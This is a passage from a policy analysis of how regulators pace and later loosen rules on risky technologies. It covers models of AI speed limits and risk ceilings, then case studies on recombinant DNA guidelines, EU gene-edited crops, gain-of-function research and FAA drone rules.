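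The guarantee covers uncertainty about the firm but not about the technology. To work out its plan, the regulator needs an estimate of p, the probability that the technology is dangerous, and the cap will be in the wrong place if that estimate is badly wrong. The theorems therefore don't help someone who thinks nobody can estimate p.

Irreversibility makes tightening much less useful here than in the sandbox model. Suppose the cap is at level 3 this year and the regulator expects to raise it to 5 next year. If the news is bad, the regulator can keep the cap at 3, but a firm that has already reached level 3 cannot go back, so any harm done at that level continues. In the sandbox model, the same news would lead to a withdrawal, which would end the harm.

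Both assumptions are realistic for some parts of AI. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, so a sandbox is possible. But it can't withdraw model weights it has published, and nobody can make researchers forget a method. The early limit matters more in those cases because it sets the lowest level to which a later regulator can hold the technology.

In 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. With hindsight, Koh and Sanguanmoo judge this premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. They do not argue that AI regulators should have started earlier. Their account fairly describes learning by doing that went well, but it doesn't establish that the risk was worth taking given what people knew in 2023.

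### Time to make the technology safer

In the models discussed so far, time is useful because it reveals whether a technology is dangerous. Time can also let people make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold when it does. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) makes this second use of time central to its model of a frontier AI lab.

The lab has a growing supply of computing power, which it divides among serving customers, making its models more capable and researching safety. The catastrophe in question is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard, or chance per month given that it hasn't happened yet, has two sources. State hazard comes from having a model of a certain capability in operation, and accumulates for as long as the model runs. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows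 yet, and depends on how far capability advances rather than how fast. In symbols, the hazard is

(h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

where h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard per unit of progress, speed is the rate of progress and S is the stock of safety knowledge. More safety knowledge reduces both kinds of hazard by the same proportion.

Slowing down therefore isn't automatically safer. A lab that takes the same steps at half the speed spends twice as long operating dangerous models. If the extra time produces no safety knowledge, the total risk goes up.

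Gan uses the model to examine four ways of pacing AI proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Option | The AI Futures Project's example | What a regulator must be able to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | No work on frontier capabilities; all computing power serves customers | That no computing power trains or improves models |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research | What companies use their computing power for |
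| Lag on research models | AI research may use only models at least nine months old | Which model is doing the research |
| Risk ceiling | At most 1 per cent existential risk per company per month | The hazard itself, as judged by outside assessors |

The pause, the minimum shares and the lag all fix how labs work. They make the dates of progress predictable, but the risk still depends on how well safety research goes, whereas a ceiling fixes the risk and lets the delay vary. If safety research achieves nothing, Gan's versions of the minimum shares and the lag raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 and 16.8 percentage points respectively. A year's pause at the start still lowers it by about 5 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the lab later passes through the most dangerous levels more quickly. That benefit could disappear if very fast progress were disproportionately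 dangerous.

### A ceiling and a deadline

Gan's paper mainly examines whether a regulator can promise both a risk ceiling and a limit on delay. Delay matters because a rival country could overtake a leader that takes too long. In the numerical scenario, development runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so the leading lab has at most 30 months to finish.

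The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 per cent each. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard about 57 times as high as the ceiling, and bringing it down to the ceiling would take about 5.8 halvings. If the lab uses all its computing power for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the total is at least 17.2 months before rounding. This fits within 30 months, but the lab would make no progress on capability during that work, so the calculation doesn't yet prove that a workable plan exists.

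Gan offers an approach called "learn-then-replay". For the first 12 months, the lab stops improving capability and devotes everything to safety. Computing power doubles every six months, so the lab then has four times as much. It can now repeat its original development path with one eighth of its computing power instead of one half, while the other seven eighths continue to go to safety research. Every milestone arrives exactly 12 months late, and the hazard reaches the ceiling only at the last milestone.

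The plan leaves an 8 per cent probability of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. It reduces the value of services to customers over five years by 13 per cent. The loss comes early, since customers get nothing until month 30. The 8 per cent figure assumes that safety research is 0.69 times as productive as in the central scenario. At the central value, the probability falls to 2 per cent.

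Below 0.69, the plan exceeds the ceiling. Below 0.57, every possible plan fails because even 30 months of nothing but safety research would not produce enough knowledge, so the regulator would have to accept more danger or give the rival more time to catch up. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan has neither found a plan that works nor shown that none exists. A lab that slows down enough to stay under the ceiling is delayed by 12 months at the central productivity, 25 months at half that productivity, and 52 months at a quarter.

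The scenario is bad for a government that hopes to wait and then tighten. Three quarters of the hazard from full-speed development falls in the last three months, and the lab exceeds the ceiling from month 13. A short pause at the start does the most good. After about month 16, a pause that leaves safety research at its usual level makes things worse, because keeping the existing model running adds more risk than the research removes. Later pauses look better if stronger models make safety research more productive and if early findings lose their value. With both assumptions, the best time to begin a one-year pause moves to about month 9, which is still well before the danger peaks.

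These numbers are only as reliable as their inputs, which are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. The group supplied the 18 months, the 75 per cent, the rival's one-year gap and the number of companies. It also estimated that strict outside assessment of each company's risk would cut the probability of catastrophe to about 40 per cent. Gan derived the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured directly, from that estimate by treating the policy as a 12-month pause.

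Other forecasts of the danger are much lower, with medians of 5 to 10 per cent in surveys of AI researchers. Gan reran the scenario with lower probabilities and found the same productivity thresholds, but this offers limited reassurance because the ceiling in those runs also falls with the danger. If a regulator kept the original ceiling, it would be easier to meet.

The plan also relies on early safety findings continuing to protect much stronger models. If half of that knowledge is lost as models get stronger, the learning-first approach needs safety research to be more productive than in the central scenario. If development at full speed takes 36 months, customers lose 43 per cent of five-year services, up from 13 per cent.

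A law containing only the monthly ceiling would not guarantee the 8 per cent result, even if everyone obeyed it. A hazard at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months gives a 77 per cent probability of catastrophe. The 8 per cent result comes from a plan that stays far below the ceiling most of the time.

### Lobbying, rivals and unmeasured hazards

None of these models includes companies that lobby the regulator. Guerreiro and colleagues name regulatory capture, in which dominant firms shape the rules to suit themselves, as a significant risk, but they assume a regulator that can't be captured. The second speed-limit theorem shows only that a government pursuing society's interests would want to keep the rule. A government might still change it under pressure from an industry that wants a higher cap, or from an incumbent that wants a cap to hold back competitors. In Acemoglu and Lensman's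 example, governments would have to keep to the slow path for 40 to 60 years despite such pressure.

These models also leave out rival states or reduce them to a fixed number. Gan sets the deadline by assuming that the rival needs a year to catch up whatever the leader does, but a real rival might speed up when it saw the leader pause, or agree to pause too. *To Regulate or Not* models an AI race directly and finds that the right policy depends on how long the race will last. If someone can win soon, those who ignore safety precautions win but harm society, so regulation appears to be needed. In a longer race, society does better under some conditions if regulators encourage risk-taking. Imposing the same rules on every race can therefore backfire, and a regulator may not know which kind it faces.

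The hardest practical problem may be measurement. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where a speed limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. Gan assumes that assessors can measure the monthly hazard of a catastrophe that has never happened. Rules about computing power are easier to check, but an inspector may struggle to tell safety research from capability research.

Guarding against errors in measuring the hazard would take a long time. In Gan's scenario, a regulator who feared that the assessors were understating the hazard by half would need one more halving of the hazard, which takes at least 2.9 months of all-out safety research. Allowing for a tenfold error would take almost ten months, bringing the minimum to about 27 of the 30 months, not counting any work on capability.

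## Biotechnology: strict rules loosened in six years and in decades

The regulators in these models loosen a rule once they learn that a technology is safe. Real regulators also need the legal power to loosen it, and opponents may fight them at every step. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research, imposed strict rules on work with recombinant DNA, but by 1981 it had exempted most of that work. European law has restricted genetically modified crops since 1990, and the first large exemption for gene-edited crops will not apply until 2028.

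### A pause, a conference and a set of guidelines

In 1972 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals into a common gut bacterium. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, thought this might be dangerous, and Berg dropped the plan after talking it over with colleagues. A year later, Herbert Boyer told a conference about methods that made it fairly easy to combine DNA from any two organisms. The scientists there were excited but worried, and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks.

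The academy appointed a committee under Berg. In July 1974 the committee asked scientists to postpone three types of experiment until somebody could assess the danger. It also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international conference. The request to postpone had no legal force, but everyone complied, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a case study of how scientists handled the risk.

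About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, along with lawyers, journalists and officials. They had no accidents to learn from and no standard way to estimate the danger, so they relied heavily on intuition. They agreed to end the moratorium and to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. The precautions included physical ones, such as safety cabinets and restricted laboratories, and biological ones, which meant working with organisms that could not survive outside the laboratory. The conference recommended continuing to postpone a few experiments that seemed too dangerous for any available precaution.

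The NIH then had to turn this into rules. Donald Fredrickson, its director at the time, describes the process in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. After several drafts, the new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee agreed on a text in December 1975, having succeeded in "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure". Its chairman telephoned Fredrickson to say the country had rules. Fredrickson wanted a public hearing first, although no law required one, because tensions were rising and the NIH would have to defend whatever it did.

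The NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They set out four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good laboratory practice (P1) to sealed high-security laboratories (P4), and three levels of biological containment. They also banned some experiments. At first they bound only researchers with NIH funding. Johnson (1982) told Congress in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that other federal agencies later adopted the guidelines for the work they funded, and that most companies chose to comply.

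The first rules were strict, but they allowed most experiments if the laboratory took enough precautions. The scientists at Asilomar expected later evidence to justify relaxing those precautions.

### Two and a half years without a revision

By Fredrickson's account, the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. Molecular biologists had written them without enough advice from infection experts, who better understood how unlikely it was that *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain used in most of the experiments, could become an epidemic germ. The biologists should also have thought harder about the levels for viral DNA, the outright prohibitions, and the treatment of organisms that already exchange DNA in nature.

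The NIH had said it would revise the guidelines often, but it had not set a procedure for doing so. Its officials had no discretion to make even minor changes, and researchers needed NIH approval for every change to a project already under way. The informality was partly deliberate, because Fredrickson feared that copying a regulatory agency's formal procedures would make the guidelines too rigid to keep up with new information.

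The lack of a procedure was a bigger obstacle. Opponents of the research focused on whether the NIH was following due process, and the guidelines stayed "practically frozen". The advisory committee began work on a revision in January 1977 and presented a complete rewrite in September. A two-day hearing followed in December, then meetings with experts on viruses and plant diseases. Health department officials raised more difficulties over the revision than they had over the original. The department published it for comment in July 1978, held another hearing in September and considered 170 letters. The new guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979.

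A 1969 environmental law required federal agencies to publish an impact statement before taking any action that would significantly affect the environment. Congress had passed it with projects like dams in mind, and Fredrickson called adapting it to the imagined hazards of laboratory work a "nightmare". The NIH decided to issue the guidelines first because the statement could take years and the voluntary agreements from Asilomar were weakening. It finished the statement in October 1977.

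By then opponents had filed two lawsuits. In one, Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, sought to stop all recombinant DNA research. In the other, the plaintiff tried to block a government study meant to measure the risk. In March 1978 the court refused to block the study, finding that the NIH had taken a hard look at the consequences. Blocking it would have removed one of the few direct ways to find out whether the restrictions were necessary.

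If the information that should have changed the rule was available by the end of 1976, the correction took about two years. The lasting harm was delayed research. Nobody has a good estimate of that harm, but the delay was short by the standards of most regulation.

### Faster changes after 1979

The 1979 guidelines exempted many experiments and reduced containment for others. According to a note accompanying *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary*, they greatly eased the requirements for *E. coli* K-12. They also added the missing procedure for changing the rules. The NIH had to publish any proposed change at least 30 days before an advisory committee meeting, the committee had to discuss the proposal and any comments in public, and the NIH director then made the final decision.

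| Date | Main changes | Months since the last version |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June 1976 | First guidelines | – |
| 2 January 1979 | Many exemptions, lower containment and a procedure for further revisions | 30 |
| 29 January 1980 | Lower containment for some K-12 experiments; many researchers now notify only a local committee | 13 |
| 21 November 1980 | Lower containment for other host cells and simpler notification | 10 |
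| 1 July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 and a few other hosts | 7 |
| 21 April 1982 | Prior review only for certain experiments; the rules stay mandatory for institutions with NIH money | 10 |

About 80 per cent of studies used K-12, so the July 1981 exemption covered most of the field five years after the first guidelines. Revisions had also become faster. The first took 15 months to go from a published draft to a rule in force, while the January 1980 revision took two.

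The new procedure doesn't fully explain this. By 1979 the court had ruled for the NIH, Congress had lost much of its interest, and scientists knew more about the risks. But the changes kept coming every year or so, which suggests the procedure at least let the NIH act on what it learned without reopening the whole dispute.

### Why the NIH was able to loosen its rules

Most importantly, these were legally guidelines, so the NIH director could change them without asking Congress. Congress could easily have legislated instead. Its members introduced 12 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978, with proposals ranging from licences for researchers and laboratories to a total moratorium until a risk assessment was complete. Two major bills, one in each house, got through full committee, but scientists lobbied hard against them and neither reached the floor. If one had passed with the containment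 levels written into it, Congress might have had to vote again before researchers could use K-12 more freely.

A standing committee also mattered, because it was always responsible for checking whether the rules were still right. After the 1978 revision the health secretary appointed 14 new members, including six who were not biologists. The committee did not approve every loosening that researchers proposed. In April 1981 it considered a proposal from Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, to turn the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. A working group objected, and in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for the version that kept them mandatory.

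Researchers kept gathering evidence under the strict rules because most experiments could continue at some level of containment. This largely avoided the problem in the two-period example, where a strict start loses much of its appeal if the restriction keeps people from learning the truth about the technology. A workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 collected old and new information about the bacteria, and some of the decisive evidence was knowledge that infection specialists could have given the molecular biologists two years earlier. The government added its own risk experiments and, in 1979, a plan for a wider programme of them.

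The drawback of this flexibility was incomplete coverage. A committee of federal agencies concluded in 1977 that only a statute could extend the guidelines to all US research. Without one, a privately funded company could legally ignore them, and some towns and states wrote their own rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, banned the research for a time and then set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. These gaps did little damage because the research was safe. If it had been dangerous, a single company that refused to follow the guidelines could have caused the harm everyone else was trying to prevent.

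### The danger may never have been real

Grace concludes that the dangers that prompted Asilomar were close to non-existent. The case is therefore good evidence of how quickly an agency can stop restricting something safe, but we can learn little from it about how well the restrictions would have worked against a real threat.

Grace thinks the precautions would have helped somewhat but doubts they would have been enough in the worst cases. The crippled bacteria that researchers developed for biological containment were less crippled than people believed. A moderate reduction in accidents also does little to protect against an extreme harm. If dangerous organisms escaped once a month, safety procedures that halved the chance of an outbreak would halve the damage from a mild stomach illness. But if the first outbreak could destroy civilisation, the same procedures would delay it by only about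 a month.

Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known that the research was safe. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 call for a pause but soon changed sides. At Asilomar, he and two other eminent scientists, Stanley Cohen and Joshua Lederberg, voted against the organisers' final document. Grace replies that even a small chance of catastrophe can justify a precaution, so supporters of caution did not have to think a disaster was likely.

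That is a good defence of the pause but a weaker one of the detailed guidelines, because Fredrickson admitted that the people who wrote them had not consulted enough experts on infection. Some of their ignorance was excusable, since scientists did not yet know how often DNA moves between organisms in nature, but some of it came from not asking those experts.

Critics also object that the scientists were judging their own field. They wanted to continue their experiments and avoid outside regulation, and some thought nobody should constrain science at all. Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy, complained that the conference participants assessed the hazards of experiments they wanted to do and neglected commercial uses and misuse. The organisers deliberately left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda.

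The first rules were too strict, although researchers' self-interest would normally favor lax ones. Researchers may have accepted tight guidelines because they feared that Congress would otherwise pass a law, which would have been worse for them. Those at Asilomar never faced the more worrying case, in which the research looked moderately dangerous but there was no strong evidence either way. Grace is not confident that the same people would then have closed down a large and exciting field. An expert committee that promptly loosens rules on a safe technology might also loosen them on an unsafe one.

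The rules did some good. Biologists had been moving into the field from other disciplines with little idea of how to handle microorganisms, and the guidelines forced them to learn. Asilomar probably also helped researchers avoid federal regulation. MIRI, the AI safety institute that published Grace's study, points out that avoiding regulation was a benefit only if such research is better off unregulated, a question the study did not try to settle.

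The guidelines have lasted longer than the fear that produced them. The 1979 version allowed for their eventual elimination. The NIH never eliminated them, but by 2015 they placed few constraints on recombinant DNA work. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed to replace them with a policy that covers all biohazards and cuts the paperwork for low-risk research. The comment period ended on 19 October.

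### European crop law from 1990 to the gene-editing ruling

The European Community passed its first directive on releasing genetically modified organisms (GMOs) into the environment in 1990. This strict-first law required anyone who wanted to plant or sell a GMO to get official consent, which depended on a risk assessment of that organism. It dealt with a harder problem than the American guidelines did, because a crop in a field can spread in ways that a laboratory culture should not.

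From about 1998 to 2004 the European Community approved no new GMOs. The directive still allowed approvals, but several national governments refused to support any until the rules were tightened. The Community adopted a stricter directive in 2001 and regulations on food, animal feed, labelling and traceability in 2003, and approvals resumed in 2004. A permit system can thus become a temporary ban without any change to the law if officials stop granting permits.

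The 2001 directive exempted plants produced with older methods of causing mutations, such as radiation, which change DNA at random. Gene-editing tools such as CRISPR, which scientists described in 2012, can change DNA at a chosen place, often in a way that could also have happened naturally. In July 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover gene-edited plants, because the methods used to make them had appeared or mostly developed after the directive.

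The ruling was based on what legislators had decided in 2001, not on new evidence of danger. It meant, awkwardly, that a plant with many random mutations from radiation could be exempt from the GMO rules, while a plant with one small, deliberate change had to go through the full procedure.

The member states asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to study the problem. In April 2021 the Commission reported that the GMO legislation was not fit for regulating certain gene-edited plants, and that its requirements could be disproportionate or inadequate for them. The law was also hard to enforce. When an edit is identical to a natural mutation, no laboratory test can tell them apart, so an inspector can't prove that an importer has broken the law.

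### The 2026 regulation and how long it took

The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Their genetic changes must stay within limits on number and size, and an authority must confirm this before anyone releases or sells the plants. They are then exempt from the GMO legislation. Category 2 covers all the others, which remain under the GMO legislation with some adjustments.

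The loosening applies only to some edited plants. A plant designed to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide cannot be in category 1, however small the edit. Plants with genes from species they could not breed with, which is what most people mean by GM crops, remain under the old rules. The regulation also leaves out animals, fungi and microorganisms on the ground that less is known about them. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti) lists the continued exclusion of farm animals and microorganisms among the reform's limitations. Less may be known about these organisms partly because the law has discouraged European breeders from working on them. If so, the restriction helps to maintain the lack of knowledge used to justify it, although evidence can still come from countries with looser rules.

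Even where legislators have loosened the rules, the change does not yet apply. The European Commission reports that Parliament and the Council adopted the regulation on 17 June 2026 and that it entered into force on 16 July, but it will not apply until 17 July 2028. Until then, gene-edited plants remain subject to the existing GMO rules. The Commission still has to adopt detailed legislation on what information developers must supply and how authorities will check it. It collected views on this in September 2026.

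How long the loosening took depends on when one starts the clock.

| Starting point | Years until the exemption applies |
|---|---|
| First GMO directive, 1990 | 38 |
| Replacement directive, 2001 | 27 |
| First CRISPR description, 2012 | 16 |
| Court ruling, 2018 | 10 |
| Commission study, 2021 | 7 |
| Commission proposal, 2023 | 5 |

The first two figures exaggerate the delay because they measure the age of the law, and regulators could not have exempted gene-edited plants before anyone could make them. The fairest comparison with the NIH starts in 2021, when a published official study found that the rules did not fit. From then, the correction will have taken just over seven years, compared with about two years for the first revision of the NIH guidelines and two months for the change of January 1980. An earlier start would also be reasonable, since the EU's food safety authority was already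 distinguishing in 2012 between modified plants that might carry new hazards and those more like conventionally bred ones.

The Commission took roughly two of the seven years to turn its study into a proposal, Parliament and the Council took about three to agree on it, and it applies about two years after that. Parliament had its position by April 2024, but the Council, which represents the national governments, did not adopt its own until April 2026.

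The statute explains only part of the delay. Many Europeans distrust genetically modified food, the EU has to reconcile 27 governments, and releasing a crop is a different matter from growing bacteria in a flask. Any of these would have slowed an agency down too, and the American guidelines also stalled while they were controversial. But the legal form plainly added time, because the EU had to pass a new law to create an exemption, while the NIH's committee could propose one at its next meeting.

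The NIH and the EU also changed different things. The NIH came to believe that its original fear was mistaken and exempted the main use of the original technology. The EU made an exception for a newer technology that resembles ordinary breeding, but after 36 years it has still not relaxed its rules for transgenic crops, the technology that first prompted them. The regulation says there is no indication that the requirements for transgenic organisms need to change now. Supporters of those rules would say they have lasted because they are right.

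### Gain-of-function research: paused, permitted and banned

Gain-of-function research alters microbes in ways that can make them more harmful or infectious, often to anticipate natural outbreaks and prepare vaccines. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the American government paused funding for some of this research on influenza, SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause a little over three years later, in December 2017, and introduced a special review of individual projects. The funding rules had been fairly permissive before the pause, so this was a tightening followed by a loosening.

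The loosening did not last. The government issued a broader oversight policy in 2024, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. The replacement took more than 14 months.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes this as the first explicit prohibition. Earlier rules targeted particular viruses or pathogens with pandemic potential, but this one covers any biological agent. A project that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research can be funded only after an independent body has confirmed that it does not, in a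 review that should normally take no more than 90 days. Researchers who fail to recognise and report prohibited work can lose their current funding and be barred from further funding for up to five years.

The ban exempts essential medical products and countermeasures against biological weapons. It also does not prohibit purely computational research, including designing new biological agents on a computer, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor developments that involve both biology and AI.

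The American Society for Microbiology objected to the policy in a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, saying that shutting down these broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. The society prefers funding safer facilities and better training. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that forty projects that agencies suspended in 2025 are still on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, so critics doubt that stopping this work does much to prevent a pandemic.

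In the article on 虎嗅网, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing advocate of stricter oversight, says that the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict. Both are possible because the policy prohibits research only if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences", and allows reviewers to weigh these against medical benefits. A strict reviewer could stop a lot of ordinary work on infectious disease, while a lenient one could approve much of what the ban was supposed to prevent. Researchers who can't predict the decision may avoid the whole area.

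An administration can change funding rules quickly, with or without new evidence, and that helped both to lift the 2014 pause and to impose the 2025 suspension. In the two-period example, regulators change a rule only after they learn whether the technology is dangerous. Nobody settled that question between 2017 and 2025. The COVID-19 pandemic greatly increased the fear of laboratory accidents, but scientists and governments still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals.

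Evidence of safety is also harder to get for gain-of-function research than it was for recombinant DNA. Researchers could study the K-12 strain under containment and show that it was unlikely to cause an epidemic. Years of safe work are much weaker evidence about the chance of a single accident that starts a pandemic, and an accident that settled the question would cause the harm the rules are meant to prevent. This uncertainty strengthens the case for a strict rule but also makes it hard to say when to lift it.

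As of early December 2026, the suspension remained in force. It continues until agencies have issued their own guidance, due by mid-January 2027, and set up the new reviews. It still affects privately funded research only indirectly, much as the NIH guidelines did in 1976. The policy acknowledges that stopping all such research in the United States would require a statute. If Congress passed one, a later administration that found the ban too broad could no longer loosen it on its own.

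## Drones and the early internet: restrictions withdrawn by agencies, courts and legislatures

Old statutes also limited how quickly American officials could let businesses use small drones. The government announced in 2007 that nobody could fly one for pay without special approval, and gave its first general permission nine and a half years later. Some government restrictions on the early internet lasted less than a year.

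### Rules for piloted aircraft, applied to drones

In February 2007 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, announced in a two-page policy notice, *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System*, that no one could fly an unmanned aircraft "without specific authority". Public bodies could apply for a certificate for a particular operation, and had received more than 50 in two years. Hobbyists could keep flying model aircraft under voluntary guidance from 1981, which advised them to stay below 400 feet. Businesses needed an airworthiness certificate. The FAA was issuing them only experimental certificates, which ruled out flying for pay, and had issued five.

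Some companies had been flying drones under the guidance for hobbyists, but the FAA now said that guidance did not cover them. Someone could photograph a field for fun but could not use the same drone to photograph it for a paying farmer, a distinction that had little to do with danger.

The FAA's restriction on small drones followed from laws that Congress and earlier regulators had written for piloted aircraft, as the agency later explained in *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016). It was not based on a study that found small drones too dangerous. By statute, anything designed to fly is an aircraft, so it needs an airworthiness certificate and a licensed pilot. A 1968 rule also requires pilots to "see and avoid" other aircraft. The FAA took this to mean seeing from on board, which no drone operator can do. A commercial pilot's licence required 250 hours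 of flying time, but the training did not cover what to do when a drone loses its radio link.

Both sides were lobbying. Manufacturers and police forces wanted lighter rules, according to domain-b's *New FAA policy note may usher in new regulatory environment for* (2007). The private pilots' association AOPA told its members in *UAVs must straighten up and fly right, FAA says* (2007) that it had been pressing the FAA to keep unregulated drones out of navigable airspace. The FAA was already studying a new category for drones that were small, slow and within the operator's sight, and the rule it finally issued in 2016 covered roughly that category.

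### Exemptions for film crews, then a general rule

In 2012, Congress ordered the FAA to write a general rule for small drones. Section 333 of the same act allowed the government to approve low-risk flights in the meantime without an airworthiness certificate, though operators still needed a pilot's licence. Cooley, a law firm that represented film companies seeking permission to fly, attributes Congress's deadline of September 2015 to pressure from the industry and fear that other countries were getting ahead.

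The FAA granted the first exemptions on 25 September 2014, to six film and television companies that had applied with the help of Hollywood's trade association. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Foxx Announces FAA Exemptions for Commercial UAS Movie* (2014), the companies submitted detailed safety manuals and agreed to use licensed pilots and keep the drones in sight and over a closed set. The FAA added an inspection before each flight and a ban on flying at night. It also required the companies to report accidents, which gave it information about the safety of the flights.

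A legal challenge also nearly ended the ban that year. In March 2014 an administrative judge threw out a $10,000 fine against Raphael Pirker, who had filmed a university campus from a drone, partly because a policy notice is not a binding regulation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reversed the decision in November and held that a drone is an aircraft. If Pirker had won, commercial drone flights could have become legal before the FAA had any suitable safety rules for them.

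The FAA opened the industry slowly because it handled applications individually. It had granted 5,551 exemptions by August 2016, according to the trade publication Commercial UAV News (2026), though the agency's own list, *Section 333 Authorizations Granted*, has 5,541.

The general rule, Part 107, took effect on 29 August 2016. It dropped the airworthiness certificate requirement for drones under 55 pounds and replaced the ordinary pilot's licence with a knowledge test, at an estimated total cost of $150 per person. Operators could fly only in daylight or twilight, and had to keep the drone in sight, below 400 feet in most cases, and away from people not involved in the flight. The FAA could waive most of these limits for an operator who showed that a particular flight would be safe.

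The FAA justified the change partly by its experience with exemptions, but its main argument was about weight. A typical light aircraft weighs between 1,300 and 6,000 pounds at take-off, so a small drone does much less damage if it crashes. Keeping the drone in sight also reduces the risk that it will hit another aircraft. Officials could have made both points in 2007, and the category they were then studying suggests that they had thought of them. The exemptions helped to confirm the argument, but Congress's deadline and the queue of applicants probably did more to get the rule finished.

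Within a year the FAA had issued more than 59,000 drone pilot certificates, and by December 2025 the total exceeded 493,000. The FAA loosened the rule again in April 2021, letting qualified operators fly at night and over people under set conditions without a waiver. It also added a restriction that made looser rules easier to enforce, requiring most drones to broadcast their identity and location.

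### Flying beyond the pilot's sight

Package delivery and long pipeline inspections need drones to fly where the pilot can't see them, which Part 107 allows only with a waiver. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the FAA had granted more than 1,000 of these waivers by December 2025. The FAA was again deciding applications one at a time, and officials told GAO that the process took a lot of work because there were no common standards for the equipment.

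An advisory committee recommended a general rule in March 2022, and Congress ordered one in 2024. The FAA missed the September 2024 deadline for a proposal and published it, as Part 108, in August 2025. A presidential order had set a deadline of 1 February 2026 for the final rule, which the FAA also missed after reopening public comments in January on right-of-way. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rule went to the White House for review on 10 July and was still there on 3 December, four days before the statutory deadline.

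The proposed Part 108 covers drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds including their load (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*). That is 24 times the Part 107 limit and about the weight of the lightest aircraft in the FAA's 2016 comparison. The main reasons for thinking Part 107 was safe were that the drones were light and the pilot could see them, and Part 108 drops both conditions. Ten years of flying small drones within sight provide useful experience, but only weak evidence about heavy drones flying out of sight.

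The proposal would also change a basic right-of-way rule. Drones must give way to every other aircraft under Part 107, but under Part 108 a piloted aircraft that does not broadcast its position would in some circumstances have to give way to a drone. Drone companies want more piloted aircraft to carry broadcasting equipment, while private pilots say that many older planes can't reasonably carry it. The hang-gliding association told the FAA that its members can't avoid drones that are so fast and hard to see.

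*Beyond Line of Sight*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies a flaw in the FAA's safety design. The FAA would require drones to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in the busiest airspace or over the most densely populated areas. Population density is a good measure of how many people a falling drone might hit, but it doesn't reliably indicate how likely the drone is to meet a crop duster. The requirement could therefore be needlessly strict over some cities and too lax over some farmland.

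### The cost of the delay

The most quoted estimate of the ban's cost comes from the drone industry's trade association, AUVSI. Its 2013 report, *The Economic Impact of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Integration in the United States*, put the loss at more than $10 billion for each year of delay. This counts sales, jobs and the spending that follows from them, much of which would otherwise have gone to something else. It also covers more kinds of drone than Part 107 later allowed.

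The FAA estimated that Part 107 would bring society a net benefit of $733 million to $9.0 billion over five years, or roughly $150 million to $1.8 billion a year. This is a better measure of the cost of delay, although it too is a forecast, from an agency defending its own rule. Cheap drones with good cameras appeared only in the early 2010s, so most of the cost probably fell in the last three or four years of the delay, and multiplying the annual figure by all the years since 2007 would overstate the total.

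The restrictions also did some harm to safety. The FAA expected drones to prevent some deaths by replacing risky piloted flights and inspections of towers and bridges. The Star's *US FAA stifling commercial drone use* (2018) reports that even after Part 107, a panel of 14 experts whom the FAA had asked for advice concluded that the agency's caution was holding back technology that could save lives. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, responders used drones to find survivors and passable roads in North Carolina, but CSIS says the line-of-sight rule hampered many of the flights that could have helped most.

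### Should drones have been legal from the start?

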